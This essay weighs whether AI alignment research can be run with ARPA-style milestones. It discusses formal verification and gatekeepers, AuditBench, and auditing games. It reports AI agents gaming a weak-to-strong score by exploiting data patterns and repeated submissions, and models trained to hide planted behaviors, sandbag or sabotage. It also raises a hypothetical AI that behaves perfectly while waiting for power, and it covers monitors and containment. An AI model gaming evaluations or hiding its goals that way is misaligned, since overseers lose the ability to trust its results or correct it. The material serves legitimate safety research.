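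He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, recognizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. If she had stayed, funders would have seen no output and dropped her. Bob has small but tangible results, so he feels he is making progress and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether his work affects humanity's survival. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it are working on whatever is easy.

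Annual reviews can end most projects on hard problems even if nobody acts foolishly and the funder never decides to abandon those problems. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a funder starts with 50 projects on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. At each annual review, 40 percent of the remaining hard projects and 90 percent of the remaining easy ones have enough to show for renewal. After three reviews, about 3 of the hard projects and 36 of the easy ones are left.

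Wentworth thinks researchers also do this to themselves. Another of his characters, Carol, realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the problem from them completely. She sees no way to start on that problem, so she goes back to an easier version and finds a reason why it is useful. Company leaders can do something similar by siding with whichever safety expert seems to let them keep racing. An agency that needs to protect its mission could pick its program thesis the same way.

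Go/no-go reviews would probably strengthen the drift, because they make a team show results partway through, while an ordinary grant-holder can wait until the end. In the invented example, reviewing every six months at the same pass rates would produce the same decline in half the time. But ARPA-E seldom used its power to end projects early, so terminations might be rare. The bigger effect would come before the work starts, when each team negotiates its milestones. Bob can promise a working demonstration in nine months. Alice doesn't know what halfway to an answer would look like, so she can't write a credible plan, and a manager who needs one will pick Bob.

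Rewriting milestones, which rescued the iron battery project at Case Western, would also be riskier in alignment. A manager who relaxed a milestone would have no agreed goal to check the new one against, so it would be hard to tell whether the team had found a better route or done what Carol did.

Wentworth's evidence is much weaker than his reasoning. He assumes that most of the field works on easy problems instead of the ones that matter, because he says proving it would take hundreds of pages, and he offers no figures on who lost funding or why. He also admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Skeptics of neural networks used to dismiss each advance as surface pattern matching that did nothing to solve the real problem of language, and they were largely wrong. Bob's subject, debate, remains one of the main proposals for supervising systems smarter than people.

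### No equivalent of a clinical trial

Critics of government funding for alignment compare the field with cancer research, where they argue that a large, politically popular budget attracts many poor projects, whose leaders end up setting the field's standards. Cancer research still makes steady progress because clinical trials eventually show whether promising treatments help patients, regardless of how much reviewers admired the laboratory work. Alignment has no comparable test to separate useful work from the rest, so the same amount of funding could do more harm there.

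*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment lacks an event that could serve as a milestone. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will take harmful actions once it is in use, but nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous model to find out. They rely instead on proxy measures, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and have to judge how much these reveal about how the model will behave in use.

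The four researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, call this kind of judgment a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one with no clear criteria for success and on which people are systematically wrong. Their paper is about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but they say the difficulty applies to human researchers too. One of their examples, steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions, is more or less a program manager's job.

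Existing safety benchmarks show how far a proxy can be from what it is meant to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 percent test only for risks defined in advance, and that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which ignore how bad a failure is. The paper points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. In one illustration, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests involving self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. These scores are close, but real users make hateful requests more often. After weighting for that, the model would answer about 70 hateful requests per million queries, compared with 11 about self-harm.

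A manager could repair that particular fault by applying the same weights. Repairing a proxy is harder when nobody has data on the outcome it stands for. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further, claiming that measuring misalignment is impossible in principle for complex enough objectives. It argues that anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal would use that measurement to build a better proxy. This argument seems too strong, because a crash test is an imperfect proxy for real crashes and still keeps some unsafe cars off the road.

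The comparison with cancer also has limits. Ordinary failures, such as a model flattering its users or revealing private data, show up after release, and companies can fix them and check again. Ground truth is missing for failures that are rare, hidden or catastrophic, which are the failures advocates most want a government program to address.

### A field without an agreed framework

Some alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and model solutions that they use to judge which problems are worth solving and what would count as a solution. Alignment researchers share a broad aim but disagree about much of the rest, including whether looking inside models will ever reveal deception. Wentworth had hoped that the field would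 settle on a framework and then speed up. By the end of 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead", because the emerging frameworks were built around the easy problems.

An ARPA program can't wait for the field to settle, because the manager has to commit to a thesis before hiring any performers. If the thesis rests on a mistaken view of how models work, the program spends its whole budget on that view and trains a group of researchers to think the same way.

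Bowkis and colleagues use an example from physics to show how unreliable scientists' judgment can be. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, a reasonable belief since sound and water waves need something to travel through. They gave it up only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An ARPA program of the 1880s might have had a thesis about the aether and a milestone to measure the Earth's speed through it. Michelson and Morley looked for that motion and found next to nothing, so they would have missed the milestone even though their result was one of the most important in the history of physics. A good manager might have recognized its importance, but would have needed the null result to be clear, and Bowkis and colleagues stress that errors last longer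 in fields where hypotheses are hard to test.

A shared thesis can also make a program's evidence look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each study has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. But if all ten depend on one theory, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss the danger, the chance is at least 10 percent. A manager whose ten teams work under one program thesis could easily report their results as independent when they are not.

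Benchmarks can then make the mistake permanent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, drawing on earlier work by Dotan and Milli, notes that a popular benchmark influences what researchers count as progress. Once one type of model scores well on it, researchers have a reason to keep improving that type and neglect the alternatives. A benchmark with DARPA's funding and name would have more influence than most.

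This argument is strongest against a single large program. An ARPA program ends after a few years, and an agency could run several with conflicting theses. Each manager would still need a way to find out if their thesis was wrong before the money ran out.

### A milestone modeled on the battery target

A manager could write an alignment target that looks a lot like the one for GRIDS. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on a problem that comes with its own number. People may one day have to supervise models smarter than they are. As a stand-in for that situation, researchers train a strong model, the student, on answers from a weaker one, the teacher, and see how close the student gets to the accuracy it would have reached with correct answers. The score is:

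performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach 80 percent with correct answers but reaches 75 percent with the teacher's, it has recovered 15 of 20 points, or 0.75. An invented milestone in the style of a battery-cost target might read:

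*Within 18 months, recover at least 0.90 of the performance gap on unseen questions about which of two chatbot answers people prefer, for less than $20,000 in computing costs.*

This milestone is specific and would have looked aggressive. Two members of the research team spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and got no higher than 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. A performer with those agents would have finished more than 17 months early. But a performer could earn such a score in at least three ways without making any model safer, and Wen and colleagues ran into versions of all of them.

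The agents exploited patterns in the data. On a set of mathematics questions, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On a set of programming questions, they sorted the solutions by which model had probably written them and learned which groups tended to be right. A student trained this way can score well without anyone having learned how to supervise a stronger model. Some of these tricks also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to catch them.

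The agents exploited being able to submit predictions as often as they liked. They tried many random starting points for training, kept the luckiest result and built on it. They also worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

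The strong model in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When the researchers tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly. Either way, a team could meet the milestone honestly on a problem this small and still have nothing that improved a model people use.

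A careful manager could block the first two routes with a sealed, single-use test on new kinds of data. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new subjects, and the best one held up on both mathematics and programming. The manager could block part of the third route by requiring a gain on a full-size model. But every version of the milestone needs questions with known answers, and the original worry was about supervising models on questions nobody can answer. Battery makers can cheat too, by reporting only their best cells, but a customer who installs the battery will find out. The researchers also say that most of today's alignment work has no outcome that a test can grade this way. A manager who insisted on a number would have to choose from the minority of work that has one, which is the drift that Wentworth describes.

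### What defenders of milestones reply

The most direct reply to the skeptics is that they are describing an older field. Karnofsky himself now sees much of the work differently. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he lists 39 projects he is excited about, many with clear goals, such as training deceptive models to study how to detect them. He thinks people who take on such a project will generally know whether it worked. By then he had joined Anthropic, which his wife cofounded, so he has a large financial stake in a company that promotes this kind of optimism. In the same interview he says that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to behave perfectly and wait, so he seems to believe that the King Lear problem remains even though projects have become measurable.

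Later results support him on the projects. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor caught attempts to cheat in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 transcripts. A program manager could put figures like these in a milestone. Anthropic still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

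Experiments on deliberately misaligned models do the most to address the lab mice problem. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic values these models because researchers can test their methods on them repeatedly. His colleague Jan Leike says in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman. Researchers including Sam Marks and Richard Ngo still disagree about how well anyone can measure progress.

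Other defenders think the talk of paradigms is a distraction and that the Apollo program is a better guide. Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences such as physics, where researchers want to understand the world and may disagree about what understanding requires. Alignment researchers want to build an advanced AI that is good for people, and they are confused mainly about how to do it. Engineers often make progress on a complicated machine without an elegant theory of how it works. This is a good answer to the demand for a framework, and it favors the ARPA model, which suits work with a practical end. It is a weaker answer to the lack of ground truth in alignment, because Apollo's engineers could test an engine on a stand and everyone would know whether the astronauts had come home.

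The strongest reply is that funders have to choose somehow. A funder that gives up on milestones will fall back on reputation, writing style or the opinions of other researchers, and none of these is obviously a better guide to what matters. In Wentworth's story, Alice lost her place without any go/no-go review. An ARPA program at least puts someone in charge who is supposed to know the subject and can back a project that has little to show, as DARPA's managers did in the 1960s. ARPA-H's temporary first leader argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology) that anyone who wants to know what makes the ARPA model succeed must be able to understand when and why it fails. A manager could apply the same idea to projects and accept, as a milestone, a clear account of why an approach fails. That would give Alice something to deliver. Someone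 would still have to decide whether her account was correct, and Bowkis and colleagues would class that as a decision people tend to get wrong.

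## The case for choosing a part of alignment that can be checked

A program manager can narrow a research problem to a part that can be checked. If nobody can measure how aligned a model is, the manager can ask instead for, say, a proof that an AI system running a power grid will cause blackouts no more often than an agreed rate. Anyone can check the steps of a proof without trusting its author, even if the author is a deceptive AI. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 based on this idea. The programme uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. DARPA had already tried this on drone and helicopter software.

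### HACMS: what a proof did for a helicopter

Computer security resembles alignment in that a system nobody has broken into may not have met a good enough attacker. Security also depends on passwords, hardware and the people with access, so no single test covers it. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) chose one part of this problem, errors in a vehicle's code that a remote attacker could exploit. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the researchers assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but could not touch the vehicle.

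The aircraft team tried out its tools on an open-source quadcopter and applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Before the researchers changed anything, a red team of professional hackers spent six weeks with the program's vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The hackers could make the quadcopter ignore its operator in mid-air, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. The program then ran in three 18-month phases, and at the end of each, the red team checked whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to attack.

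In the first phase, the team rebuilt the quadcopter's software, ending with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the software never misuses its memory, which rules out a large family of attacks. They also proved that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that any proper message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually get to the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks to break in and could not.

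The second phase is closer to the alignment problem, because the researchers put something untrustworthy on board. One computer kept the aircraft stable, and a second, the mission computer, handled flight plans and messages. The researchers used seL4, a small operating-system core that an earlier team had proved correct, to divide the mission computer in two. One side held the verified security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station, and the other ran ordinary, unverified software for a camera. The red team received full administrator rights on the camera side, so it could run any code there. After six weeks it had not broken out of that side or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test it attacked the quadcopter from on board during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying. The safety pilot in the helicopter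 noticed no difference in how it handled.

None of this covered radio jamming, faulty chips or physical tampering, and the proofs about memory and messages didn't address where a helicopter should fly. In the third phase, the team added software that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a set area. They proved that software correct too, although a person still had to mark the area on a map.

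A proof can also fail through its assumptions. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its author proved that it translates correctly. In 2011 John Regehr, who tests compilers with random programs, reported 325 bugs across several compilers. Some were in CompCert, in a part that the proof left out and in its incorrect description of the hardware. The testers found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, which the proof did cover, after about six years of processor time.

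HACMS is good evidence for restating a problem, because the manager had a target that a team could miss and hostile testers to check the result. But DARPA funded the program partly because seL4 and CompCert already suggested that it could work. Both had also taken a lot of labor. The seL4 team spent two person-years writing about 10,000 lines of code and 11 more writing a 480,000-line proof that the code was correct.

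### The gatekeeper

David "davidad" Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the original thesis by the programme's first director, applies the same arrangement to AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple objects that ordinary safety tests try only a finite number of questions. Finding a fault is informative, but finding none is little evidence about the questions that weren't tried. He would prefer a guarantee that covers every starting condition in an infinite range.

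The guarantee would come from a "gatekeeper", a combination of AI tools and checking software that decides whether an AI system may act. For a power grid it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by AI models, write a mathematical model of the grid, with its power stations, lines, demand and weather. People review every change to it, as programmers review code.
2. They write a safety specification in the same language, stating which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely those outcomes may be.
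3. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a controller for the grid, in a form that makes proofs about it easier.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification under every condition the model allows.
5. A small program, itself verified, checks the proof. If the proof holds, the controller can start work.
6. While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If they stop matching, a simpler backup takes over.

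The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. The AI can search by any method, honest or not, because a false proof will fail the check. This answers Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem, in which a model that seems honest may only have learned to hide its cheating, because the engineers don't need to know the controller's goals.

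*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this design into a general framework. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a numerical safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Each part can be more or less rigorous. The scale for specifications runs from no specification to one that captures everything people might want in every situation, which is roughly the whole of alignment.

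### A bound on harm, worked through

Dalrymple's sample specification limits the chance that an AI controller hurts somebody who would otherwise have been fine:

probability (someone is harmed when the AI acts, and would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

Suppose an AI controls the batteries on a local grid, and the model allows four kinds of day. The numbers here are invented.

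| Kind of day | Probability | Harm if the AI does nothing | Harm if the AI acts | Counts against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98895 | None | None | No |
| One power line fails | 0.01 | Yes | None | No |
| Two power lines fail | 0.001 | Yes | Yes, to the same people | No |
| A sensor gives false readings | 0.00005 | None | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row counts, so the probability is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, and the controller passes. The formula gives the controller no credit for preventing harm on one day in a hundred. A controller that never did anything would score zero, the best possible score, so Dalrymple also asks for better performance than existing systems. The formula also treats one injured person the same as a thousand.

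Now suppose the sensors' failure rate is known only to be between 1 day in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000. The proof has to hold for every rate in that range. At the highest rate, the probability of harm is 0.0002, twice the limit, so the controller fails the check. Dalrymple intends this caution. He wants a modeling language that can handle both risks with known odds and risks with unknown odds.

The model could also be wrong. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time, the chance that it fails at some point during the day is up to 1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁸⁸, or about 0.0003. That is nearly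 three times the limit that the proof was supposed to guarantee. Engineers would also have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure from experience, since no proof supplies it.

Somebody also has to choose the limit. If a limit of one in 10,000 applies to each day separately, it allows about a 3.6 percent chance of harm over a year. In a revision of the thesis later in 2024, Dalrymple planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists to work out how the people affected should set specifications and acceptable risks. This question matters more than usual here because a method that makes an AI obey any specification will work for bad specifications too.

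### What the thesis set as its exams

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), each meant to answer an objection from skeptics. TA1, Scaffolding, was to answer the claim that nobody can write down what safety means in the real world. Its teams would produce the modeling language, the proof checker and tools that a grid engineer without advanced mathematics could use. TA2, Machine Learning, would go to a single institution and answer the claim that a provably safe AI could not compete. The institution would train a controller for a complex system. The controller would need to have proven limits on risk and still beat uncertified rivals on performance and resilience, though only in simulation. TA3, Applications, was to show that somebody would use such a system, and its target was to have an organization running one in production.

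Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration, in at least one narrow field, of AI that outperformed existing operations and would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. He listed criteria for choosing the field. Scientists should already understand it, so that the difficulty lies in the number of interacting parts. Small changes in the starting conditions should not overwhelm the prediction. There should be an existing method to compare against, and versions of the problem in many sizes, from trivial to beyond current practice.

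Balancing an electricity grid fits well. Engineers know the physics, operators already do the job every minute of the day, and mistakes are serious enough to make operators wary of AI. The combined demand of millions of households is fairly regular, even though nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle. The thesis also mentions supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

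These exams are better than those available in most alignment research. A manager could tell whether a controller had a valid proof and whether it beat the old system. The exams are still less precise than the $100 per kilowatt-hour target in ARPA-E's battery program, because the thesis does not specify how much better the AI must be, and the 1 in 10,000 figure is only an example.

The exams for the early work are even looser. Dalrymple planned to judge the mathematicians in TA1 largely by how much they built on one another's results, and partly by "subjective review". He expected them to change problems every quarter or even every month. That is sensible for theory, but it means a program chosen because its end result can be checked would still spend its first years on work that a manager has to judge by taste, as DARPA's managers did in the 1960s.

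### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

The obvious objection to any plan like this used to be the labor that seL4 took, but that objection is now much weaker. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, noted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that AI systems had gone from solving 26 percent of a standard set of formal mathematics problems to 63 percent within a year, and they have become much stronger since. If AI can find the proofs, the remaining difficulty is in the model and the specification, which are the subject of most published criticism.

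Critics point out that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not about the physical world. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could show that the design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on its hardware and on conditions on Mars.

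Some of these critics assume that the framework is meant to ensure a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that it requires only a limit on the probability of harm, and the paper supports him. Dalrymple's revision loosened the requirement further by accepting estimates that are certain to become correct given unlimited computing time, provided they also involve a deliberate search for the worst cases. The framework paper ranks such methods one level below the minimum for what it calls strong guarantees. The change made TA2 more feasible but the word "guaranteed" less accurate.

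The two sides argue most concretely about biology. The framework paper suggests an AI that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harm stays below a set limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper and turned down co-authorship. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says such an AI would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a simulation of a single very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life.

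Ammann answers that a model can be true without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair could let the virus in. Requiring viruses to pass this check would also ban some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the check is too hard for now. It would also miss a sequence that codes for a poison, which can do harm without infecting anybody.

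Steve Omohundro, another co-author, has a more modest version. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine refuses to make any others. Engineers could plausibly build that, and it might be very valuable. But the board would still have to determine which sequences are safe, and the proof would not make that any easier.

For AI that deals with people, no such board could list every acceptable action. The framework paper uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The paper considers requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but researchers cannot yet reliably find out what a chatbot believes. A simpler stand-in for harm might work until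 a capable AI starts optimizing against it. These same difficulties led skeptics to say alignment was not ready for milestones.

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where outsiders can dispute them. I-beams and bridges became safer in a similar way, as engineers replaced trial and error with theory. This is a fair defense of having a model, but it doesn't make the model right. The reply also leaves out an advantage of real-world tests, which is that a trial on a real grid includes whatever the modelers forgot.

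The monitor and the backup controller are the better reply. Ammann describes a design in which the powerful controller needs a proof for only the next couple of steps, as long as the backup could still bring the system to safety from wherever those steps leave it. Predicting the next ten minutes takes a much less accurate model than predicting the next ten years. This works for a grid, where operators can see trouble and have a safe state to return to. It would help less with an AI that persuades people of things, because a backup controller can't change their minds back.

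### How much stays outside

Ammann acknowledges that natural language is too open for this approach, so it will not produce safe chatbots, and that it does not try to change an advanced AI's goals. It is meant to contain AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not so advanced that it could escape by discovering new physics. Hatfield-Dodds finds the advocacy frustrating because supporters talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that it is important. He admits that the two arguments often come from different people. He also called the whole agenda "vaporware". Another commenter replied that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA was paying for projects to test it.

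The list of 15 challenges that DARPA published for AI Forge gives a rough idea of how much the approach would cover. Confining agents in secure environments looks like the second phase of HACMS, and recording the origin of every component could probably be formally specified too. It is hard to see how anyone would write a formal specification for explaining a model's decisions, or for judging scientific work by an AI that surpasses human experts. The approach would work against only some of IFP's sleeper agents. A gatekeeper could stop a grid controller with a hidden trigger from causing a blackout even if nobody ever found the trigger, but it could not stop a model from giving an army's analysts slanted answers whenever they mention a certain city.

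Building the gatekeeper also raises part of the alignment problem again. Dalrymple expects AI models to draft much of the world model and the specification, and would limit those AI models to roughly human ability and have people audit their work. If they make subtle mistakes, accidentally or deliberately, the proof will be valid but the system will be unsafe. Auditing a mostly machine-written model of a national grid sounds a lot like the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues say people get systematically wrong.

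These problems affect software least, because a program's behavior is already a mathematical object. Ammann argues that securing the world's critical software would remove much of what a rogue AI could attack, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has since moved toward tools and cybersecurity. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software but does not consider it an AI safety agenda. He seems right that it would not align anything, but it could still limit the damage a misaligned system does, and a manager could check the result.

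Dalrymple made a bolder argument that a checkable part might be enough. If AI inside gatekeepers could produce a decent share of AI's economic value and help defend against rogue systems, governments and companies could agree to use powerful AI only that way until the danger had passed, and leave the rest of alignment for later. He modeled this as a game between two rivals, where a catastrophe scores 0 and winning the race with unrestricted, well-behaved AI scores 1. Each rival can expect 0.66 if both choose the guarded path and 0.28 if both race. If only one races, it can expect 0.51 and the other 0.08. Neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so the agreement could hold.

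Those scores depend on a guess that unrestricted AI has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Dalrymple chose 50 percent because it was the least confident figure. With his other numbers unchanged, breaking away from the gatekeeper becomes the better choice once the chance falls below about 34 percent. By his formula, a company that put the risk at 20 percent, which most people would still call horrifying, would do better to break away.

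## Whether progress in alignment can be measured well enough

A proof can settle whether a grid controller meets its specification, but most alignment research deals with models for which nobody can write such a proof. The first disagreement among the three positions is over whether a program manager could still set meaningful milestones for that research. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) makes one of the few concrete proposals for doing so.

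Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, contrasts alignment with the parts of machine learning where researchers can score their progress, as Bowkis and colleagues also do. People who design new kinds of model, for example, try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Someone could game this measure, but specialists agree that lowering it usually counts as progress. Marks thinks alignment suffers from having no equivalent. He says newcomers don't know what to work on, and experts can't measure whether interpretability or debate is working, so they argue about it and a few prominent people end up steering everyone else. A team learns whether its project went well mostly from how others receive its paper.

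Marks proposes a numerical measure of progress for one part of the field, alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad habits. Researchers would build tools for an AI agent that does the investigating. They would judge a tool by whether it raises the agent's win rate, the share of attempts in which the agent finds the hidden flaw in a standard set of test models.

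### How an auditing game produces a number

In an auditing game, one team secretly trains a flaw into a model, and auditors try to identify it using whatever tools the rules allow. The first team knows the answer and can score them, which is rare in alignment research. Anthropic ran an early blind game with four teams of researchers. Its model had learned to do whatever would be rated highly by "reward models", the programs that grade answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams identified the flaw. In another game, auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Auditors who could only prompt the models and read the replies did not succeed.

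Games with human auditors are a poor way to measure progress, since they take up experts' time and an auditor who has learned the answer can't play against the same model again. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so one researcher can run the same game hundreds of times during a project to see whether a new tool helps.

Anthropic introduced such agents in July 2025 in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent, which had tools similar to those of the human teams, found the root cause of the model's behavior in 10 to 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when another system pooled findings from many attempts, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment*. A second agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors. When Marks wrote the proposal soon after,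 the field had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) added 56 models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The team gave each copy one of 14 behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. The models often revealed their behavior when asked, so the team then trained them not to, again in two ways (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

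The auditor was always Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with the target, used one extra tool if it had one, and submitted ten guesses. Another model then checked whether any of the ten was right. Each tool got 16 attempts on each of 56 models, or 896 in total.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many scraps of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
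| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A way to push the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools work by moving the target model out of its usual assistant role, where it has learned to hide things. The honesty tool did harm because it made models report faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead.

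The win rate depends heavily on which models are the targets. On models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts, averaged over all the tools, and the best tool reached 86.6 percent. On models that had learned from demonstrations and were trained more strongly against it, the average was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Depending on the targets, a milestone of 60 percent could therefore have already been met or be beyond any known method.

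The scoring is also generous. An agent can make nine false accusations and still win with the tenth, whereas a company that received ten accusations about a finished model would have to investigate them all. A manager would need a second target for false alarms, measured on models with nothing wrong with them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such models in a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. A person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so they were easy to catch.

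A program could not use AuditBench as its test, because the team has published the models and the answers. It would need new models whose details are kept secret, like those IARPA's TrojAI program uses for hidden triggers. Marks estimates that the model in the first game took 8 to 12 person-months to build and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3. Twenty of them would take 30 to 60 person-months, which seems a small expense for a DARPA program.

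### Marks and Ngo

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied to Marks that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. Ngo thinks great science comes from new concepts, which can't be compared with the old ones on a single scale. He sees machine learning as the last field alignment should copy, because it is dangerous partly as a result of researchers trying to improve their numbers without explaining how artificial minds work. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimize a proxy that somebody else designed.

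Ngo argues that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Biologists before Darwin could list what puzzled them, but predicting which of those puzzles evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with the theory. Galileo could measure some quantities, but Ngo thinks that if physicists had then devoted themselves to improving those numbers, they would have missed most of what came later, because they could not have known which numbers mattered.

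Ngo also holds that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. On this view, several of the problems Marks lists seem healthy. Newcomers to a confusing field should be unsure what to work on, and experts who can't tell which research bets are succeeding should admit it and keep disagreeing.

Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, and says the same is true even of a badly chosen concrete problem. But Marks is defending one particular metric, the win rate, rather than asking people to invent metrics in general, and says critics who think it is a bad target should explain what is wrong with it. Marks thinks people with a real insight can usually show it by solving a problem nobody else can. The atomic physicists of 1945, for example, produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible.

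Ngo never quite explains this. He comes closest when he remarks that proxies in alignment are bound to be bad because of the nature of the problem, which would rule out any numerical measure. Marks makes the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether auditing researchers should try to raise the win rate.

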